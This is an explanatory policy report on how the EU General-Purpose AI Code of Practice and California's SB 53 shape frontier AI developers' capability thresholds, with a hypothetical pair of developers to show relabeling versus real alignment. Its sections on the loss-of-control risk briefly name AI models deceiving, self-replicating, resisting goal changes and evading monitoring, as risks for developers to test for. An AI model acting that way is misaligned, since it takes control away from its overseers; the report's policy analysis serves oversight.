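# How the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 changed AI developers' capability thresholds

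## Capability thresholds and the tests for whether they align

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a model's developer says a severe risk begins and stronger safeguards become necessary. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also explain how they test for the thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one. At first, companies wrote these frameworks by choice and in their own terms. Since 2025, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) have brought them under regulation, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all revised or added to what they publish. The question is whether a threshold now means the same thing from one company to the next, or whether the companies have renamed their old thresholds.

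A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs more than ordinary protections. In biology, a model below the threshold might explain to a student how to grow a harmless bacterium, as a textbook would. A much stronger model might coach the same student through obtaining a dangerous pathogen, growing it and correcting mistakes at the bench, until the student has made a weapon they could never have made alone. A developer with a safety framework defines the threshold in advance and tests new models against it. The tests described in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follow five stages, from the idea for a weapon through to its release. If a model falls short of the threshold, the company can sell it under its usual rules. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must first add protections, which may include filtering out dangerous answers, watching for misuse,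 and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against better-equipped thieves.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), reaching a threshold means that the risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the company must upgrade them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as "predefined notions of risk". Setting them in advance matters because a company that waited for the finished model would be choosing its threshold with a product ready to sell and a launch date near.

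A developer could instead set limits on risk rather than capabilities, such as a maximum number of expected deaths per year. That would be more principled, since the deaths are what people want to prevent. But nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably enough to base release decisions on them, whereas a company can at least test whether a model has a given capability.

### Names and promises before regulation

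Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its own framework the same year. Google DeepMind (2024) published a framework it called exploratory on 17 May 2024, covering risks it judged to be beyond the models of that time.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish such documents before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it had chosen them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Most other choices were left to the companies. They could define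 thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards they had built or the setting in which they deployed the model, so all sixteen could have kept the commitments with thresholds that could not be compared.

At the Seoul summit, Yi Zeng, who directed a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, called for "interoperable" thresholds in a comment printed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). One example they gave was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. This example specifies an actor and a harm, but no baseline for measuring the added help and no test for whether a model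 can provide it.

Most of the companies published frameworks. By December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An undated version of METR's index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that had made the Seoul promise but had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

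Before four of the largest developers revised their frameworks under the new rules, their names for capability thresholds had little in common. By then, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in its second version, and Meta had built its Frontier AI Framework around a list of catastrophic outcomes.

| Developer and date of text | Names of the levels | What a level described |
|---|---|---|
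| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3, ASL-4) | A set of safeguards; separate capability thresholds decided when the company moved up |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, Critical | High: the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it opens a new one |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) | An ability that could pose severe risk without added safeguards |
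| Meta, 2025 | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds | How far the model would help to bring about a listed catastrophic outcome |

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, such as "ASL-3", are standards of protection, while OpenAI's "High" is a level of danger that calls for protection. Anthropic's entry therefore does not belong on the same scale as the others.

The table describes policies that developers have since revised or supplemented. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and had reached version 3.3 by late May. Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest text. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Meta's 2025 thresholds centered on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe,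 but its later framework changed this to whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one.

### The two regimes

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps companies can take to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain that the Act's safety requirements bind every frontier company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code and use it to show compliance. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.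 Signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, and according to Kodama and Chen, enforcement by the European Commission starts in August 2026.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Only "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework. They must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also follow their own frameworks, and Kodama and Chen put the maximum fine for a breach at $1 million per violation.

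Both regimes use computing power to decide which companies they cover, and leave it to the companies to describe dangerous abilities. This division fits the wide agreement among specialists in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that training compute alone is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable. But because each company writes its own thresholds, two companies can satisfy the same rule with substantively different ones.

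### Five questions to ask of any two thresholds

Five questions separate a likeness of headings from a likeness of meaning.

1. Do the two frameworks cover the same risk categories?
2. Do they have the same number of levels, in the same order?
3. Is the trigger the same: which actor does the model help, against what baseline, to do what harm?
4. Does each company need the same evidence before it declares the level reached?
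5. Does the same consequence follow?

A company can often match another's risk categories and number of capability levels just by editing a document, so agreement on them is weak evidence that thresholds align. In April 2025, OpenAI cut its scale from four levels to two, saying that "low" and "medium" "were not operationally involved" in its work. A company could as easily add two such levels to look more like a four-level rival, without changing how its staff work. Agreement on categories is somewhat stronger evidence, because a risk missing from a framework may get no threshold at all, and a company that adds one in earnest has to build tests for it. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. Companies that list the same category have still committed only to examine that risk.

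Triggers are harder to agree on, because a change in any part of one can move a model across the threshold. One part is the baseline, the help a person could get without the model. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons fixed the baseline at the tools available in 2021, while Meta's word "uniquely" left it open. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* questioned whether Meta's model still uniquely enables a scenario that another model could also carry out. If it doesn't, the baseline rises whenever any company releases a stronger model, and a model that would have crossed the threshold in January can fall short of it in June without having changed.

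The definition of the actor can be just as vague. OpenAI's threshold depended on help to "novice" actors, and a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was unclear whether this meant enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Definitions also differ in the size of the harm. In 2025 OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured people in the thousands, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53 uses more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

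Anthropic and OpenAI set different burdens of proof for deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was well short of a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. OpenAI combined preset scores on automated tests with "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and left the decision to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Given the same ambiguous test result, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards, while OpenAI's group could have decided that the model had or had not reached the threshold, or asked for more research. The stricter rule also becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement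 than it would have liked.

A threshold costs a company money through the measures it triggers. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. It undertook to withdraw the model or delete the weights if it could neither meet the standard nor find an adequate stopgap. OpenAI required safeguards before it released a model at High, and at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. If a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, provided that it said so publicly, that overall risk did not meaningfully rise and that it stayed more protective than the rival. A company without such a clause has made a different commitment, even if the rest of its text matches. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* disagreed about what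 companies should do after a breach.

Regulation also gives developers an incentive to keep their thresholds vague. A large developer in California can now be fined for breaking its own framework, and a precise trigger with a fixed consequence is much easier for the state to enforce than a vague one. This is a reason to expect companies to converge on headings before substance, though it does not prove that they have done so.

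Some differences between companies' thresholds may have good reasons. A company that releases its model weights for anyone to download faces different dangers from one that sells access through its own servers, and may need different thresholds. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defended qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is "nascent and evolving". The questions also measure only whether thresholds agree, so if every company had set the same wrong threshold in 2023, the frameworks would have aligned perfectly without protecting anyone.

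### An invented pair

Two imaginary companies, Developer A and Developer B, publish the following for biological weapons.

| Question | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Biological weapons | Biological weapons |
| Levels | Tier 1, then Tier 2 | Tier 1, then Tier 2 |
| Trigger for Tier 1 | The model helps a science graduate, compared with internet search alone, to make a known pathogen that could kill 50 people | The model helps a team of experts, compared with the best AI tools on the market, to make a new pathogen that could kill thousands |
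| Evidence | Tier 1 applies unless tests rule it out | Tier 1 applies only once a trial demonstrates it |
| Consequence | No release until filters and stronger security work | Release goes ahead, and staff monitor use |

Both companies finish equally capable models. For each model, a laboratory asks three groups of 20 science graduates to attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. Of the 20 in each group, 2 succeed with internet search alone, 5 with a rival's model that is already on sale, and 6 with the new model.

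Developer A compares 6 with 2, cannot rule out Tier 1 and holds the model back. Developer B's threshold concerns experts and new pathogens, so the trial is irrelevant to it, and B releases its model. A regulator who read only the summaries would see "Tier 1: reached" for A and "Tier 1: not reached" for B, and would naturally suppose that A had built the more dangerous model.

B can adopt several of A's rules and still not reach the same decision. Suppose B adopts A's actor and harm but keeps its own baseline. It then compares 6 with 5 and finds almost no difference. If B also adopts internet search as the baseline, it compares 6 with 2. But in a trial this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in ten, and B's rule requires a demonstration, so B does not declare Tier 1 reached. If B also accepts A's rule on evidence, it has to do so, but it still releases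 the model because its framework requires only monitoring.

Relabeling means giving an existing threshold a new name or number without changing what triggers it or what happens once it is reached. B would have been relabeling if it had called its levels "Elevated" and "Severe" until a law arrived, and then only changed the names to Tier 1 and Tier 2. Substantive alignment is agreement between developers on what triggers a threshold, what evidence shows that it has been reached, and what happens then. A reader can detect relabeling by comparing one company's old text with its new one, and alignment by comparing two companies' texts from the same period. These are separate questions, because a company can change the substance of its thresholds and end up further from its competitors, while two companies whose triggers, evidence and consequences already matched would still match after changing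 only the names.

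## What the EU Code of Practice requires of risk tiers

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to write their own tiers for each systemic risk, and to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the final rules as ten commitments, broken down into more detailed measures. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, chose these independent experts to lead the drafting.

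Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, analyses each one through tests and risk modelling, and then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it then compares these estimates with criteria it set beforehand. If the signatory finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps.

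### What the framework has to contain

Under Commitment 1, each signatory adopts a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must describe and justify the company's risk tiers, outline the safeguards each tier would require, and explain who is responsible for managing the risks. It must also disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence the company's decisions to proceed, but a company that takes no outside advice can comply by saying so.

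Signatories must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. For example, if a company has three tiers for cyber-attacks and its best model has reached the first, it must estimate when a later model will go beyond the first tier, but it does not have to make a separate estimate for the third. Because each company sets its own tiers, two companies that both forecast reaching their next tier in 2027 may be expecting very different models.

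A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. This prevents a company from writing its first tiers after a launch, but the company can still move an existing tier after seeing test results. If it does, it must add a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed the text. Anyone with the full changelogs could fairly easily tell whether a threshold had been changed or only renamed, but companies don't have to publish their frameworks in full.

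### What counts as a tier

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached.

The company may add other elements to the definition, such as a risk estimate or the model's propensities (a tendency to deceive, for example). But a tier defined only by an expected number of deaths would not qualify. A company also cannot easily justify putting a model in a lower tier on the grounds that the public version refuses dangerous requests. In the context of risk assessment, Samwald and colleagues generally use "model" to cover all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards.

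The Code requires measurable risk tiers but does not define "measurable". On a strict reading, a tier needs a test and a pass mark. On a looser one, it is enough that experts can judge from the evidence whether a model has the capability. Other parts of the Code and an earlier draft favour the looser reading. The Code lets signatories express their risk estimates in words alone, and its examples include "moderate" and "critical". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already required measurable tiers, and gave the example of a model that could completely automate cyber-attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The example included no score, though the draft offered it only to show how to structure a tier.

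The Code requires companies to define a risk tier that their model has not reached. If a company has one tier for cyber-attacks and its new model reaches it, the company has to define a higher one. But companies choose the number of tiers and the distance between them, so a company could comply with a single tier far beyond anything its models can do, or with four that its models would pass within two years.

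When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin for improvements to the model after testing, abilities that testing failed to bring out, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose two companies both set a cyber tier at 60 successes in 100 simulated attacks, and both have a model that scores 54. The first treats the tier as reached because it allows 10 points for better tools that users may attach to the model later, while the second allows only 5 points and treats the tier as not yet reached. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk, and either company could argue that its margin is.

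A company can use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four listed in Appendix 1.4.

### The four specified risks

Every signatory has to assess each of its models for these four risks and define tiers for them.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials |
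| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers |

This list largely gives signatories the same risk categories. It can also force companies to change their frameworks. For example, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months before the Code came out, but a signatory now needs at least one tier for harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but they decide which of those risks their models pose.

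The four definitions do much less to align triggers. Both the CBRN and the cyber definitions cover significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Developer A's hypothetical tier for helping a science graduate fits the first description, and Developer B's tier for helping a team of experts fits the second. Neither definition gives a baseline or a number of casualties. The Code also counts CBRN as a single risk, so it is unclear whether a company needs a tier for each of the four kinds of weapon or could write one that covers only biology and chemistry.

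Loss of control is the broadest of the four risks. It covers deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. One company might define its loss-of-control tier by a model's ability to automate AI research, and another by a model's ability to escape monitoring. A model could then reach one company's tier and remain well short of the other's.

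### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before proceeding. It may need to withhold the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it from the market, and it must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment.

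A model can reach a tier without its risk becoming unacceptable. The company explains in its framework how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability, and it sends the AI Office a detailed justification of its judgment for each model. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster or number of deaths, so two companies can both satisfy Measure 4.2 by following their own criteria, even if one accepts a risk that the other would refuse.

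Under the measure, every company must determine that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. The measure leaves open whether, at the earlier step of assigning a tier, a company should treat a model as having reached the tier when a test is ambiguous.

| Matter | Common to all signatories | Left to each company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Four specified risks and a process for finding others | Which other risks its models pose |
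| Levels | At least one tier that the model has not reached | Number, names and spacing of tiers |
| Trigger | A measurable definition that includes capabilities | The actor, the baseline and the size of the harm |
| Evidence | State-of-the-art evaluations and a safety margin | The tests, the pass marks and the width of the margin |
| Consequence | No proceeding until the company finds the risks acceptable | The safeguards for each tier and how much risk is acceptable |

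Much of the freedom in the right-hand column comes from the word "appropriate". Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted it 107 times in the safety section of the third draft and asked who would decide what it meant. In the final Code, Measure 4.1 alone uses it three times, to describe the tiers, any criteria that replace them and the safety margin.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as best. A company can therefore defend its tiers partly by pointing to its competitors' tiers. If the other companies already agreed on tiers, this definition would help to make one that lagged behind match them, but it settles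 very little while they disagree. The AI Office could still object to a tier that met only the letter of the Code, because signatories accept that every measure must be read in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

### How the wording changed

In December 2024, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called for companies to define tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". It also called for them to align their choice of tiers with international approaches and any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. If the final Code had kept these provisions, a given tier at one company might have meant roughly the same as the corresponding tier at another.

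The chairs deleted the comparable scale in March 2025, explaining that it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. One company could have defined its tiers by capabilities and another by expected harm, and there is no obvious way to put the two on one scale.

| Wording on tiers | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
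| Risks that need tiers | Every identified risk | A selected list; optional for other risks | Every identified risk, unless tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four |
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale and type of use, or a mixture | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, risk estimates, or a mixture | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
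| Tier that must exist | One at which the risk is unacceptable, potentially without safeguards | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Comparison between companies | A common scale where possible | No common scale, but alignment with best practice endorsed by recognised international bodies, or with AI Office guidance where available | Neither clause |

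The final text then removed most of the flexibility that the chairs had cited. All tiers must now include capabilities, so every company's tiers are at least the same kind of thing. A common scale would therefore be easier to draw up than it was in March, but the chairs did not bring it back.

The third draft required a company to define an "unacceptable" tier, a level of risk that it would not accept, at least without safeguards. The final text instead requires a tier of capability that the model has not reached, and the company has to explain separately how it decides what risk is acceptable. A tier can therefore serve as an early warning without marking a risk as unacceptable. The final text is also stricter in one way, because a company whose model has passed its unacceptable tier with safeguards in place now has to add another tier, whereas under the third draft it could have kept the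 same scale.

The final text relaxed several other demands. The third draft called for forecasts, in numbers where possible, for each tier whose capabilities none of the company's models on the market yet had. The final text requires only the estimate for going beyond the highest tier already reached. Companies can now describe the safeguards for each tier at a high level, rather than in the greatest detail that the science allows. The third draft also asked companies to make their best efforts to track progress towards the tiers with quantitative indicators, and to express safety margins in numbers where possible. The final measures on risk estimates and safety margins include neither request.

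The rule on proceeding became firmer, however. Under the March draft, companies would have committed to using their findings to "inform" the decision, and to taking steps if they deemed a risk unacceptable. Under the final text, they may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable, though they have more room in how they reach that judgement.

The second draft also used, as an indicator of compliance, the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target by writing a sentence about each risk. The chairs dropped all such indicators in the third draft and said that companies could game several of them.

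### Which way the influence ran

The Code drew partly on existing industry practice. In July 2025, a mapping hosted by the University of Oxford matched the Code's measures to what companies were already doing. The Code's chairs listed industry best practice among their sources, held workshops with providers and received 336 survey responses to the second draft alone. They tied the measure on outside input to commitments companies had made in Seoul, and said that publishing redacted frameworks was already common in the industry.

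A company practice that predates a similar measure in the Code does not prove that the drafters copied the company, since both may have taken the idea from the same researchers or the same summit. The similarity can also be loose. For example, almost any capability threshold would match a requirement to define tiers by capabilities, whether the threshold concerned novices or experts, 50 deaths or thousands.

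If the Code largely describes what companies were already doing, a company can comply with much of it by relabeling thresholds it already has. For example, a company with two existing biological thresholds could call them Tier 1 and Tier 2, check that its model had not reached the second, and add a forecast and a justification. That would satisfy most of Measure 4.1 for that risk without changing either threshold.

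The Code may also have changed what companies do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the final text, predicted that the Code would probably shift frontier companies towards safer practices. Such a shift would be easiest to see in requirements that a company had not met before. If a signatory with no threshold for manipulation added one after July 2025 and built tests for it, that would be decent evidence of the Code's effect, though companies also revise their frameworks for their own reasons. Adding a tier number to an existing cyber threshold would be very weak evidence.

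### A template for companies to copy

Common wording could also spread without an order from the AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a ready-made framework written as if by an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the third draft of the Code and secondarily on its own study of common elements in existing company policies. It released the text into the public domain in English, French and Chinese, with editable versions.

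The template supplies wording for all four risks. Its CBRN tier describes a model whose expert-level guidance significantly increases the chance that non-experts succeed with chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. The cyber tier closely resembles the chairs' illustration. One loss-of-control tier covers a model that could roughly double the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI, or replace entry-level machine-learning researchers at a fraction of the cost. Another covers a model that could undermine human control while evading active monitoring.

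If several companies adopted these passages, their tiers would refer to the same actor and level of harm, which is more common ground than the Code itself provides. They could still disagree about whether a model had reached the CBRN tier, because its wording has no baseline. METR also noted that scores on its suggested cyber and CBRN benchmarks do not clearly show how capable a model is of causing real-world harm. It left radiological weapons out of the CBRN tier because it expected them to kill few people, so any company that copied the passage would leave them out too.

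METR (2025) updated the template, which is optional, on 13 August to follow the final Code, including a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers, and produced a comparison version in November. METR cautioned that the August text might not fully adhere to the Code and did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The earlier version included a reminder that the Code does not prescribe the sample tiers.

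### Legal weight and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the default and straightforward way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The binding duties are in the Act itself, and adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the stated objective reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs. A signatory's tiers could therefore satisfy Measure 4.1 on paper and still fall short of the Act.

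By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary. xAI has also signed. Only signatories with models that pose systemic risk must write tiers, because the Safety and Security chapter does not cover other models.

### What outsiders can see

Each signatory gives the AI Office its full framework and a report on each model, including the test results, the reasons for judging the risks acceptable and details of the safety margin. The public may get much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if, and to the extent, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish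 a framework summary at all if all its models are about as safe as, or safer than, models that count as safe references under the Code.

This rule, too, became weaker during drafting. The second draft required companies to publish their frameworks, with redactions. The third required publication only where necessary for managing risk, which the chairs said fit the AI Act better. By July, companies only had to publish a summary.

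A company's public summary can show which risks it covers and how many tiers it has, while the baseline, pass mark and safety margin stay in the confidential version. Two companies' summaries might therefore look identical even if the companies would make opposite decisions about the same model. Companies could also use nearly the same tests but describe them differently in public. The AI Office can compare the full texts, but outside researchers see only what each company chooses to release.

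A developer that hasn't published a framework may still have one. METR's undated index lists no published framework for Mistral AI, which committed to signing the Code. If Mistral has a model that falls under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, it may have given the AI Office a complete framework without publishing it. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers less room to keep their frameworks private, because it requires them to publish one.

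## What California's SB 53 requires of thresholds

Two sections of California's Business and Professions Code contain most of SB 53's rules on thresholds. Section 22757.11 defines catastrophic risk, and section 22757.12 lists what a framework must describe.

### Which harms count

Under the definition, which the legal publisher Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

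- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from:

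- information that the model outputs, if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data)
- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm that the model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The act also does not count a loss in the value of equity as damage to property, according to the full copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If an attack destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the owner's stock market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count.

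The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably. If a model committed twenty unconnected frauds of $100 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The condition about human oversight narrows the definition further. A criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is arguably supervising it, so the attack might not qualify. The EU Code's cyber risk, by contrast, plainly includes models that help people carry out attacks. Many developers' cyber thresholds focus on help to human hackers, and on this reading those thresholds go beyond what California requires. California's list also omits harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks.

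For weapons, the definition specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it, so it fits a threshold about novices as well as one about trained scientists. The working group that advised the state had recommended looking at marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what earlier technologies such as search engines already made possible. The definition includes part of such a baseline, because it excludes information that is publicly available from sources other than foundation models. A company cannot rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, so the baseline would not rise with every new release. But the exclusion covers only information, and much of the worry about biological weapons is about coaching and troubleshooting, which may have no close equivalent in a library. A company may also use a different baseline when it writes its own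 threshold.

### What "may" leaves open

*California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The second is defining and assessing the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

The word "may" makes multiple tiers optional, so a company can comply with a single threshold. If its model passes that threshold, the company does not have to write a higher one, whereas Measure 4.1 of the Code would require it to. The clause also omits the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable, and it does not require a score, an actor, a baseline or a list of safeguards. A company would have described an approach to defining and assessing thresholds if it described a model that enables biology graduates to make a known pathogen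 and explained how it would run a trial to find out, or if it described a model that its safety committee believes could materially increase catastrophic risk.

The size of the harm is less open, but not settled. A threshold has to help identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, which begins at 51 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's 2025 framework was built around harm to thousands of people. A regulator could argue that such a threshold would miss a model capable of helping someone kill 60. OpenAI could reply that nobody can test for the difference, since finding that a model can coach someone through making a pathogen doesn't show how many victims there would be. The clause gives no rule for settling this.

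In September 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) stated that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. An earlier version had defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but late amendments merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told the committee they appreciated a change to the level of detail required in frameworks. Yet the act's preamble describes companies' voluntary reports as inconsistent and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The threshold clause makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it.

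Nobody has yet settled how little a company can write about its thresholds. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document", and might argue that a document with only a sentence or two on thresholds does not comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California had to make in carrying out the law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but it has no power to write or approve capability thresholds.

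Some of the other nine topics could make thresholds more alike over time. A company has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body published a common biological threshold, each company would have to explain how it had adopted the threshold or why it had not. A framework must also cover how the company applies safeguards based on its assessments, and how it reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, so a threshold can matter before a model goes on sale.

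### What binds a company

SB 53 sets no minimum for a threshold, but it holds large developers to the standards and methods they choose, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025).

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model at the biological threshold until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat the model's filters. If the developer finds that a model has reached the threshold and releases it while the testers are still working, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the model harmed nobody. If the developer had promised only to consider outside testing, the same release could have been lawful.

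The maximum penalty applies to each violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. A large developer can also be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident or making a prohibited statement. The act does not define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a premature release is one violation or a new one every day. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue for a year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the act, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

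A company may change its thresholds. It must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This is a publication deadline rather than a waiting period, so a company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 5 March that would have crossed the old one, and publish the new text and its reasons on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old text still bound the company on 5 March because it was the only published version, but the section is unclear on this point.

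SB 53 does not define "material" either. Changing the actor in a threshold from a novice to an expert would surely be material, but only renaming "High" to "Tier 2" probably would not be, so a company could relabel its thresholds without publishing a justification. The public justification is still the law's most useful requirement for telling relabeling from real change. The Code also requires a changelog, but signatories don't have to publish it.

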